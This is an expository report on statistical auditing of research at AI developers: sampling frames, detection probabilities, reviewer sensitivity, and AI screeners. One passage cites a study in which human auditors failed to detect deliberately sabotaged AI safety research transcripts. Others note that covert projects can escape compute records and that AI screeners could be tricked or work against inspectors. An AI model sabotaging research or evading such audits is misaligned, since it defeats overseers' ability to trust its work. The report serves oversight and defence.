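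To test whether a list is complete, auditors have to take cases from another record and check whether they appear on the list. Checking listed cases against their files shows only that the listed cases exist. Suppose a developer lists 400 contributions. The auditors draw 50 large jobs at random from the log of the company's computing cluster and try to match each one to a listed contribution. They can match 45. About 10% of large jobs therefore belong to unlisted work, and if the same share holds for contributions, the company has about 444 of them.

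Now suppose that 5% of the listed contributions have a serious problem, but 25% of the unlisted ones do, perhaps because nobody expected to have to explain them. That makes 20 listed problem cases and 11 unlisted ones. A flawless review of all 400 listed contributions would give a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 7%, and it would miss more than a third of the problem cases.

Auditors can use several records for this test at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to see how the company allocates computing power for research, its code repositories and development plans, and its approval gates, which are the points where a project needs permission for a large training run, internal use or public release. Each has gaps. For example, an approval gate only produces a record if someone asks for approval, and a repository contains only the code people put there. The record also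 has to be independent of the list. If a company built its list from the code repository, the list will look complete when checked against the repository, even if a whole project is missing from both.

Computing records are the hardest records for large projects to avoid leaving. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that covert research can escape an audit, but argue that frontier work needs a lot of computing power, which companies don't let projects use without tracking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, gives a reason to doubt that computing records cover everything. It cites an earlier analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, can supply.

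Scher considers small clusters effectively undetectable when they could be anywhere in the world. Small jobs are easier to detect inside one company, because the cluster log may include them. But a small job is hard to pick out among thousands, and a researcher could run it on a rented machine instead. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. Computing records are therefore a good check on the list of large training runs but a weak check on early ideas.

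Scher also proposes that organisations regularly submit statements from several employees in different divisions, perhaps five or more, that no prohibited research is active or planned. A developer could easily adapt this by asking people in infrastructure, finance and research to sign the audit frame. Someone determined to hide a project would sign anyway, but being asked to sign might remind a manager of a project they had forgotten.

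### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In *simple random selection*, every case in the frame has the same chance of being picked. The auditors don't need a theory about where problems are, and the precision of their estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of reviews.

Simple random selection can miss small groups. If one team produced 20 of a company's 1,000 contributions, a random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of including none of that team's work. *Stratified selection* prevents this by dividing the frame into groups, such as teams or types of work, and drawing at random within each. Auditors can sample a small but important group more heavily, as long as they weight each group's result properly when they estimate the overall rate. Because selection within each group is random, the sample still supports an estimate for the whole.

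Risk-based selection finds more problems per hour than random selection if the signs of risk are good, but its results don't represent all the cases. Northeastern lists several grounds for choosing a study, including the risk to participants, complex procedures, and an investigator or coordinator who handles many studies at once. The last makes sense because an overloaded coordinator is more likely to make mistakes. The list also includes random selection from all active studies. An office that mixes these grounds without recording which one led to each visit can't later say what its results represent.

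#### Splitting 100 reviews

Suppose an office can review 100 of a developer's 1,000 contributions, and 50 of the 1,000 have a serious problem. The auditors treat a lack of human comments on the code as a sign of risk. Serious problems occur in 30 of the 200 contributions with this sign (15%) and in 20 of the 800 without it (2.5%). The auditors pick their risk-based cases at random from those with the sign. For simplicity, assume they recognise every problem they see.

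| Random reviews | Risk-based reviews | Problem cases found, on average | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | Yes, but less precise |
| 0 | 100 | 15 | No |

Choosing all reviews by risk finds three times as many problem cases as choosing them all at random. But it has no chance of finding the 20 problem cases without the sign, so the office would never learn that they exist. Splitting the reviews evenly between the two methods finds twice as many problem cases as random selection alone and leaves some chance of finding those without the sign.

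Suppose the office splits its 100 reviews evenly and finds serious problems in 2 of the 50 randomly chosen contributions and 8 of the 50 risk-based ones. It should report these results separately. The random set gives an estimate of 4% for the whole company, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. The risk-based result describes only contributions with the warning sign. Combining the two sets gives 10 of 100, or 10%, which is twice the true rate. If the office moved to 80 risk-based reviews the next quarter, the combined figure would rise to about 13% on average, even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

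There is a correct way to combine the two sets, if the auditors record which contributions had the sign. Say that ten of the 50 in the random set had it and 40 did not, with one problem case in each group. Then the auditors have reviewed 60 contributions with the sign and found nine problem cases (15%), and 40 without it and found one (2.5%). Weighting each rate by its share of the frame gives

$$0.2 \times 15\% + 0.8 \times 2.5\% = 5\%$$

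which here happens to equal the true rate exactly. This works only because the auditors drew at random among the contributions with the sign. If they had picked the ones that looked worst to them, no weighting could repair the estimate.

Bodkin and colleagues also want reports to separate audits that provide coverage from those that auditors chose because of risk. Under their rules, auditors may normally drop a case after a first look if the risk seems low, but they must go ahead with any case that came from the random or stratified draw. Otherwise, the random set would slowly turn into a second risk-based one. AUASB's standard does let auditors replace an item if the planned procedure doesn't apply to it, but not because a team is busy or a project is dull.

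#### Whether the signs of risk are any good

If contributions with few comments were no worse than the rest, the 50 risk-based reviews would find 2.5 problem cases on average, the same as 50 random ones. The office would have a less precise estimate without finding more problem cases. The random set helps to detect this because it includes both kinds of contribution. But with one or two problem cases in each group per quarter, a real difference could take a year or more to become clear.

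Bodkin and colleagues propose several signs for AI developers, such as how long people spend inspecting what AI agents produce and how often they revise the documentation. Most need internal data, and nobody has piloted them. Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures don't prove that people understand the work, and that a change in them doesn't prove the opposite.

A sign used to choose cases for review must also distinguish one case from another. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code in the open-source data had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. So a rule that flagged any project with fewer comments than in 2024 could flag most of the projects on the list. Comparing each contribution with similar work from the same quarter would be more useful.

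### An experiment with pollution inspectors in Gujarat

Economists have tested on factories how much it helps to let inspectors choose which sites to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. It began in August 2009 and included 960 industrial plants. The researchers randomly assigned 480 plants to be inspected at roughly double the usual rate and left the other 480 under the usual regime. The regulator's staff had no say in which plants got the extra visits.

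*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that, under the usual regime, plants in both groups had received about 1.2 inspections on average in the year before the study, and about 40% had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know which inspection reports came from the treatment group, so they had no obvious way to treat those plants more harshly or leniently.

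Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly, and the effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, the improvement came from some plants that would have been just above the legal limit moving to just below it, while heavy polluters mostly carried on as before.

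The extra visits found many more plants in the treatment group with readings above the limit or above twice the limit. But the number with readings above five or ten times the limit was the same in both groups, because the regulator already knew many of the worst polluters and visited them often. The regulator punished only extreme violations, sometimes by closing the plant, so an average plant had little reason to fear another inspection. Microeconomic Insights says such a plant would escape a penalty even if it were inspected every day.

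Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator chose its targets and how plants responded. In the model, half of the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Simulations suggest that inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this estimate comes from the model, not from directly comparing two groups of plants. The regulator's information was still poor, because it judged a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each.

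#### What carries over to research

The experiment supports giving experienced auditors some freedom to choose what they review, especially if they can draw on a history of visits. It also shows that finding more minor violations may change little if only extreme ones have consequences. An ethics office that doubled its random reviews but acted only on flagrant abuse could see similarly little improvement. If it required a correction for every confirmed problem, as many universities do, random reviews might achieve more than they did in Gujarat.

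The factor of three doesn't carry over to training runs. A factory keeps the same boilers in the same place for years, so last year's reading is a good guide to this year's, but a training run happens only once. Auditors can use the record of the team behind the run, but the team may be new, or may be using AI agents differently than it did a few months earlier. Nobody has shown that having few comments on code predicts a serious research failure as well as a bad reading predicts a dirty factory.

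The random inspections in Gujarat also came on top of targeted ones, so inspectors were already watching the worst offenders. Random visits might add more in a new programme that doesn't yet know who the worst offenders are. An AI developer in its first year of audits would be in that position, and should probably start with a larger random share and reduce it as it learns which signs of risk are reliable.

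The experiment was designed to test whether inspections reduced pollution, not whether random selection is a good way to measure how common a problem is. Yet the researchers could judge the regulator's choices only because some inspections were random and could be compared with the chosen ones. An audit office that lets its staff pick every case has no such comparison, so it can't tell whether their choices reflect good judgement or habit.

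## How many cases to review

Once an office has set aside hours for random reviews, it has to decide how many to do. The easiest number to calculate is how many reviews are likely to find at least one problem case if problems are common. Auditors call this *discovery sampling*. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, auditors usually expect to find everything in order, so a single defective item in the sample often triggers some action.

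### The detection formula

If a share $p$ of all cases have a serious problem, a randomly chosen case is sound with probability $1-p$. Two cases are both sound with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ cases are all sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. The detection probability $D$ is what remains:

$$D = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 5%, ten reviews have a 40% chance of including a problem case. Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of reviews that would raise this to 90%:

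$$n = \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.95} \approx 44.9$$

An office can't do nine tenths of a review, so it needs 45. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers for their proposed audits at AI developers:

| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

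Raising the chance of finding at least one failure from 90% to 99% takes about twice as many audits. Each batch of 45 has a one in ten chance of missing every failure, so two batches have a one in a hundred chance of missing them all.

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. At a failure rate of 25%, that many audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Looking for a high failure rate makes sense because they are mainly worried about a systematic loss of understanding. But the chance falls to 58% if the rate is 5%, and to 16% if it is 1%. At a steady 5%, the chance would reach 97% after a year, but by then the company might have released models that depend on the faulty work.

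Rare problems need much larger samples. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses the same formula. For a 99% chance of seeing an event at least once, an auditor needs to review 228 runs if the event happens in 2% of runs and 459 if it happens in 1%.

The table assumes that auditors choose cases at random, that failures are independent of each other, and that a reviewer recognises every failure.

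### Samples that aren't random

An auditor who picks the cases that are easiest to get may end up with the best-documented ones. If 2% of those have a problem, compared with 5% of all cases, 45 reviews have a 60% chance of finding a problem instead of 90%. The auditor may not notice the bias. According to the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting traded plants for pests, haphazard selection often appears random because inspectors aren't conscious of favouring anything.

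Choosing cases by risk can instead reduce the number of reviews needed. In the earlier example, 15% of the contributions with few human comments had a serious problem. Fifteen random reviews within that group have a 91% chance of finding at least one, about the same as 45 reviews across a company with a 5% failure rate.

Auditors also can't keep drawing samples until they get one they like. If 5% of cases fail, a random sample of 45 has a 10% chance of containing no failures. If a company could ask for five separate samples, there would be a 41% chance that at least one contained no failures. The IPPC considers it unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result.

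### Reviewers who miss problems

With a sensitivity of $s$, the chance that a randomly chosen case has a problem and the reviewer notices it is $sp$, so the formula becomes

$$D = 1 - (1-sp)^n$$

If the sensitivity is 50%, detecting a 5% failure rate is as hard as detecting a 2.5% rate with a perfect reviewer. The office then needs 91 reviews for a 90% chance of detection. With only 45, the chance is 68%.

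Plant inspectors make the same correction. For a 95% chance of detecting an infestation when 5% of units are infested, IPPC's tables give a sample of 59 units if the inspector never misses a pest, 74 at a sensitivity of 80%, 119 at 50% and 598 at 10%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends similar sample sizes for checking records of AI agents taking tests, with about 75 records for human reviewers, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 for automated scanners, assuming 50%. The paper's sensitivities are cautious assumptions, not measurements.

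Extra reviews give the office more chances to find a problem that reviewers notice at least sometimes. No sample is large enough to find a problem that reviewers miss every time (a sensitivity of zero), such as an invented medical record that matches an invented report.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 45 reviews of sound cases have a 90% chance of producing at least one flag. An office therefore can't treat a flag as a detected problem until someone has confirmed it.

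### Problems concentrated in a few teams

Failures in research often share a cause, such as a careless manager or faulty software. Whether this affects detection depends on how the auditors draw their sample.

Suppose 100 teams have 20 cases each, and all 100 problem cases belong to five teams that get every case wrong. If the auditors draw 45 cases at random from the full list of 2,000, they still have a 90% chance of including at least one problem case, because every case is equally likely to be drawn whichever team it belongs to.

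Auditors could save time by choosing nine teams at random and reviewing five cases from each, since they would have to learn about only nine projects. They would still do 45 reviews, but the chance of finding a problem would fall to 38%. They would find one only if they chose one of the five bad teams, and after the first case from a team, reviewing the other four would add no information.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

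$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases the auditors review per team, and $\rho$ (rho) measures how alike cases from the same team are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different teams, and 1 if each team's cases are either all good or all bad. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent reviews. In the example, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 1 = 5$, so the 45 reviews are equivalent to nine independent ones. The detection formula gives 37% for nine reviews, close to the exact 38%.

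With a lower $\rho$ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 45 reviews count as only 25 independent ones and the formula gives a detection probability of 72%. This is only a rough guide, because statisticians developed the design effect to describe the precision of an estimated rate, not the chance of finding a failure. The beta-binomial distribution, which IPPC considers ideal for clustered pests, gives about 80%. Both calculations depend on how clustered the failures are, which IPPC acknowledges inspectors generally don't know.

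If the auditors choose 45 different teams and review one case from each, the chance of finding a problem rises to 95%, which is higher than with a simple random draw. But the auditors then have to understand 45 projects.

Checking that every team is sound takes far more reviews than checking the company as a whole. By IPPC's tables, 58 clean reviews are enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of 2,000 cases have a problem. If those cases are split among ten teams with 200 each, auditors need 51 clean reviews per team, or 510 in total, to say the same about every team.

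Even then, each verdict has its own chance of being wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) deals with a similar problem by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the groups. For ten groups, each with a very large number of cases, this raises the number of clean reviews required per group from 59 to 104.

### Small frames

The basic formula treats the frame as endless. In a small frame, every sound case that the auditors review and set aside raises the share of problem cases among the rest, so they need fewer reviews. If $b$ of the $N$ cases in the frame have a problem, the exact detection probability is

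$$D = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $n$ sound cases divided by the number of ways to choose any $n$ cases. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric form.

A team with 40 contributions, two of them bad, again has a failure rate of 5%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one bad contribution, the basic formula gives 45 reviews, which is more than the team has contributions. The exact formula gives 27, or about two thirds of the team's work, so auditing a small set of contributions still requires reviewing a large share of them.

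Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, derived an approximation for people with only a pocket calculator. For 95% detection, it is

$$n \approx N(1 - e^{-3/b})$$

To check whether ten or more of 400 voting precincts have corrupted results, this gives 104 precincts. The exact answer is 103.

Beyond a few hundred cases, the size of the frame has little effect on how many reviews are needed. At a failure rate of 5%, IPPC's tables give 37 reviews for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure in a frame of 100, 41 in a frame of 200, 44 in a frame of 1,000, and 45 in a frame of either 2,000 or 200,000. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains in it, where a handful is enough to find a black one whether the sand comes from a cup or a beach.

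### What a clean result means

An office that finds no failures in 45 random reviews can't conclude that there are none. It can work out the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^{45} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 6.4\%$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 6.4%, fewer than one in 20 such samples would be clean. This is what "95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 6.4%" means. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 6.4%, because that chance would also depend on what the auditors had reason to believe beforehand.

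The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After $n$ clean reviews, the upper limit is about $3/n$, which for 45 reviews is 6.7%. The rule works because $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Rivest's version is that if you test enough cases to expect three bad ones on average, you will almost always see at least one.

In a frame of 2,000, a failure rate at the upper limit of 6.4% would mean almost 130 problem cases. If reviewers catch only half of the problem cases they see, the limit rises to 12.9%, or more than 250 cases. So 45 clean reviews don't rule out a 5% failure rate, even though the sample had a 90% chance of including at least one problem case at that rate. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 59 clean reviews, again assuming perfect reviewers.

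Clean results from very small samples mean even less. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage in repeated runs of the same task. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 36.9%. For tasks with none in 16 runs, it extends to 20.6%. (These intervals are two-sided, so they are a little wider than one-sided ones. By the same method, the limit after 45 clean reviews would be 7.9%.) Nebraska's minimum number of routine reviews a year is also eight, so a year of clean reviews there could easily miss a common problem.

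### One of many bad cases, or one in particular

If 100 of 2,000 cases are bad, a random sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one bad case. Its chance of including any particular bad case is only 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. On average, the sample includes just over two of the 100 bad cases.

The low coverage matters less if the bad cases share a cause. If all 100 come from one faulty testing script, finding one may lead the company to the script and allow it to correct the rest. If they are unrelated mistakes, the company has to find each one separately to correct it.

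For a 90% chance of reviewing one particular case, the office would have to review 1,800 of the 2,000. Reviewers with 80% sensitivity can't reach 90% detection for that case even by reviewing everything. Rivest assumes an adversary who corrupts as few objects as necessary, and accepts that finding out whether *any* fraud has occurred could require testing every object. An employee who wants to hide a sabotaged training run is similar to that adversary, but may need to sabotage only one run.

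Election auditors can calculate how many bad cases would do real harm. Rivest assumes that nobody would dare to change more than 20% of the votes in a precinct. Moving that many votes from one candidate to the other changes the gap by 40% of the precinct's votes. If precincts are equally large, overturning a lead of 1% of all votes therefore requires changing votes in at least 2.5% of precincts, or ten out of 400. This is why his example requires 103 audits.

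An election won by a wide margin needs far fewer audits than a close one. McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, consider a race with 500 precincts that one candidate appears to have won by 60% to 40%. Reversing that result would require corrupting at least half the precincts, so auditing seven gives a 99% chance of finding a bad one. When the margin is very small, they say, a full recount may be necessary. Research auditors don't have a margin of victory to work from, but they can ask how many bad cases the company or the public could tolerate.

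### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Many programmes review a fixed share of the frame, such as 5% of cases. This is simple to explain and gives every case the same chance of review, but the chance of detecting a common problem depends heavily on the size of the frame. The table compares a 5% rule with a fixed sample of 45 cases, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that the failure rate in each frame is 5%.

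| Cases in the frame | Reviews under the 5% rule | Chance that the 5% rule finds a problem case | Chance that 45 reviews find a problem case | Chance that 45 reviews include one particular case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 23% | 95% | 45% |
| 400 | 20 | 65% | 91% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 90% | 2.25% |
| 10,000 | 500 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 0.45% |

The chance of detecting a common problem depends mainly on the *number* of cases reviewed. Under the 5% rule, a small office will probably miss a problem that affects one case in 20, while a large office keeps reviewing long after it has almost certainly found the problem. In every row, a particular case has just a 5% chance of being reviewed, even when the office does 500 reviews, because that chance depends only on the *share* of cases reviewed.

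McCarthy and colleagues made the same objection to proposed laws that would have required hand counts in 2% to 10% of precincts. If 8% of precincts have miscounts, a sample of 60 has at least a 99% chance of including one, however many precincts there are. A 10% sample has less than a 60% chance in a district with 100 precincts, and in a district with 1,000 it requires counting 100 precincts for little benefit over counting 60. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on fixed-percentage audits, and state laws on them did not seem to be based on any rigorously defended criteria.

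A fixed percentage makes sense if the office cares about the absolute number of bad cases. By Rivest's approximation, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one bad case when there are about 59 of them, almost regardless of the size of the frame. For a 1% sample, the number is about 300. IPPC notes that a 1% infestation rate means ten infested units in a shipment of 1,000 and 100 in a shipment of 10,000, so inspectors who want to limit the number that get through may need to look for a lower rate in larger shipments. An office with a 5% rule should therefore be able to explain why it chose a sample that can reliably detect a problem only when there are about 59 bad cases.

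If even one bad case is unacceptable, every case has to be reviewed, which is feasible when there are few of them. A developer that makes five releases a year can review every release decision, even if it can review only a few of the thousands of experiments behind them. But if each review has a sensitivity of 80%, the reviews would still miss 20% of bad releases on average.

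## What a short review catches and misses

When researchers planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to experts, the experts typically found a quarter to a third of the errors, far below the 80% sensitivity of the invented office's four-hour review. But those experts had only the manuscript, while an office can decide what its reviewers check, what they may see and how long they have.

### Building the review

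A focused review needs a fixed list of checks, so that two reviewers look for the same things and the office can add up their results. The list should focus on the items where an error would do the most damage. *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain* describes a trial for people with muscle and joint disorders in which monitors check consent, eligibility, randomisation, the main outcomes and harmful events in full, but only 20% of everything else. *Research monitoring practices in critical care research*, a survey, found similar priorities among other monitors. Of the 49 respondents whose units made site visits, 45 said they checked eligibility and 44 said they checked the consent process.

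A shorter review may miss very little. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* compares sites where monitors checked everything with sites that switched to partial checks. On-site monitoring took 11.99 hours per participant with full checks and 9.67 with partial ones, and monitoring led to similar numbers of corrections (24.3 and 21.8 per participant). When monitors later went through the remaining records at the partial sites, they corrected no high-risk data.

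The list also has to fit a time limit. According to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trial units, a site visit took one day at 27 of 34 units and needed only one person at 27 of 34. Without a limit, a reviewer who notices something interesting can easily turn a focused review into an unplanned deep audit while other cases wait. If time runs out, the reviewer should record which checks are unfinished and not count them as passed.

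Reviewers should look at evidence where it was first recorded. For a patient in a trial, this is the hospital record rather than the form the hospital sent to the trial office, and for a training run it is the run's own log rather than a chart in a presentation. A folder the team prepares for the review contains only what the team chose to include.

A reviewer who closes a case should write down why, in enough detail for a second reader to disagree. An example is "Recalculated the main result from the raw outputs and got the same figure; did not check where the training data came from." A note that says only "No concerns" is useless to anyone who reads the file later. The FDA's drug centre overturned about a quarter of its inspectors' "no action" recommendations, which it could do only because the inspectors had written reports.

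### Documents, raw data and questions

Suppose a team at an AI developer reports that a new training recipe raises a model's score on a test from 62% to 67%. A reviewer who reads the write-up can quickly check whether someone approved the run, whether both models had the same computing budget and whether the conclusions match the results table. These checks catch contradictions and missing paperwork, but they won't reveal that the 67% is wrong if every document repeats the same error.

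To trace the result, the reviewer rescores the model's stored answers and checks whether the score is still 67%. This takes longer but catches copying mistakes and some faults in the scoring software. If the team ran the test eight times, kept the best score and deleted the other seven, rescoring won't reveal it. It also misses invented raw data. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, mention a stroke trial in which one site had fabricated data on 438 patients. Site visits missed the fraud, which first came to light through central checks of the trial's data.

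The reviewer can also ask the team how many times it ran the test. Questions can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Scher includes interviews with researchers among the ways to verify a ban on AI research, and notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's staff. Answers still need checking, and confident speakers may make weak work sound better than it is. In a short review, it probably makes sense to read the documents first, trace the most important result, and use the remaining time to ask about gaps.

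### Errors planted in manuscripts

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which problems are there. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, an average sensitivity of 25%. The study tested whether reviewers would do better if they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports, and found that neither made a difference.

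Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received face-to-face training or a self-study package after the first paper, but this helped only slightly.

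Reviewers missed many errors whether or not they rejected the papers, but those who didn't reject them found fewer. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. So reviewers often passed a paper because they hadn't noticed the problem, rather than because they had judged it tolerable.

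Other results are similar. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by groups of AI agents, describes an experiment in which 203 human reviewers caught roughly a third of the ten major errors planted in a paper. 68% of the reviewers overlooked that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies already in reports of randomised trials, so low detection rates aren't limited to planted errors, which might be unusually hard to spot.

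Haste doesn't seem to explain all of this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a pooled analysis, includes a BMJ trial in which reviewers, whether or not they had been trained, spent just under two hours on a manuscript on average.

These figures are for individual errors, while an audit needs to know how often reviewers flag a bad *case*. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, and the chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is

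$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^9 \approx 95\%$$

A short review has a 29% chance of catching a case with a single error. The estimate for cases with many errors is too optimistic, because reviewers differ in how careful they are. Still, a short review will probably catch a thoroughly careless project and miss a good one with a single serious mistake. An office that reports one sensitivity for both kinds of case will misjudge how often it catches single mistakes.

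Auditors with a checklist and access to raw data should do better than journal reviewers with neither, but they may do worse if someone is trying to deceive them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Redwood Research and others, found that 90-minute human audits of AI research records did not distinguish deliberately corrupted work from honest work significantly better than chance.

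### Checking data against the source

Clinical trials have long traced results through *source data verification*, in which a monitor compares the data a site submitted with the original medical records. Some trials do this for a sample, but according to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, many try to check all of their data.

*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures what this achieves in a trial of drugs for severe COVID-19. The trial enrolled 1,111 patients while the pandemic made site visits impossible. After the treatment groups had closed, a funder asked for extensive checks. Monitors verified 340,532 data fields from 333 patients and found errors in 1,234 fields, or 0.36%.

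The work took 61,073 hours, or about 50 per corrected field, and cost $6.1 million. Nine corrections changed a patient's recorded recovery day, by a median of two days. The monitors also found two harmful events that the trial had not recorded anywhere, but neither was related to a study drug, and no conclusion about any drug changed.

The trial may have had fewer data errors than most, because staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient and some sites transferred data automatically from hospital systems. The sites also helped choose which patients the monitors checked, so the error rate may not apply to the other patients. Abbasi and colleagues had also helped run the system they were evaluating.

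Monitors checked all 533 patients in the cancer trial studied by Tudur Smith and colleagues, so there was no selection problem. The main result, on survival, barely changed. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two treatment groups, was 1.18 before and after the checks. But the result for tumour response, which depends on how doctors read scans, changed considerably. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a response in the two groups, fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two sets of data included different scans.

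The complete check also missed things. It found 125 scans that the original data lacked, but overlooked 35 that the original data included. It also missed four patients whom the trial's staff had already found to be ineligible, one of whom had the wrong type of cancer. For survival, Tudur Smith and colleagues took dates of death from the national register and got almost the same result without opening any patient's file.

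*Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* points out that random errors hardly bias a randomised trial if it is large enough, which helps explain why so many corrections change so little. If clerks mistype dates at random, they do so about equally often in both groups. But an error that always pushes in the same direction, such as when a scoring program marks blank answers as correct, can bias even a large study. Reviewers of AI research would therefore usually learn more from rerunning the scoring on a few dozen answers than from comparing a thousand copied numbers with their originals.

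### Letting AI screen every case

An office could have an AI system do the first review and read everything. Scher suggests this for enforcing research restrictions, with AI screening all production and research code at AI developers. Inspectors would have to confirm that the screening happens every time it should, and that the AI is competent, can't be tricked and isn't working against them.

An AI screener can catch more problems than human reviewers, even if it is less accurate, because it can read every contribution. Suppose a company has 1,000 contributions, of which 50 have a serious problem. If people review 100 at random with a sensitivity of 80%, they catch four of the 50 on average. A screener with a sensitivity of only 60% that reads all 1,000 would catch 30. The most successful AI system tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) cost about 30 cents per paper,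 though a research contribution with all its code and logs would cost more.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle (a changed second decimal) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). On astrophysics, the best of twelve systems was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues had built. It runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims.

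Two earlier tests used other errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), the best model located 39.1% of errors that undermined a paper's main claims, even with ten guesses per paper.

| Test | Who reviewed | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 221 people | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 people per paper | 9 major ones in each of three papers | 29% to 33% |
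| *FLAWS* | Best AI model | 713, each tested separately | 39% |
| *To Err Is Human* | One AI checker | 90 | 60% |
| Litvak | Best AI system | 100 in ten papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best AI system in each field | 177 in astrophysics, 180 in machine learning | 71% and 81% |

The errors in the table differ in kind and difficulty, so it can't be used to rank people against machines. It does suggest that a good AI screener can be useful for a first read. But a bad one is close to worthless. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, and two small models built for reviewing papers found less than 3%. An office therefore has to test the screener it uses.

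#### Errors that repeat across all cases

When one AI system screens every case, its blind spot affects all of them and reading more cases doesn't help, whereas one person's blind spot on a team of ten reviewers affects only a tenth of the reviews.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems because they tend to miss the same errors. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. If the eleven systems he ranked had missed errors independently of each other, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have escaped them all. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a reader needs. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a similar result for a panel of nine AI judges, which amounted to about two independent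 votes after allowing for shared errors.

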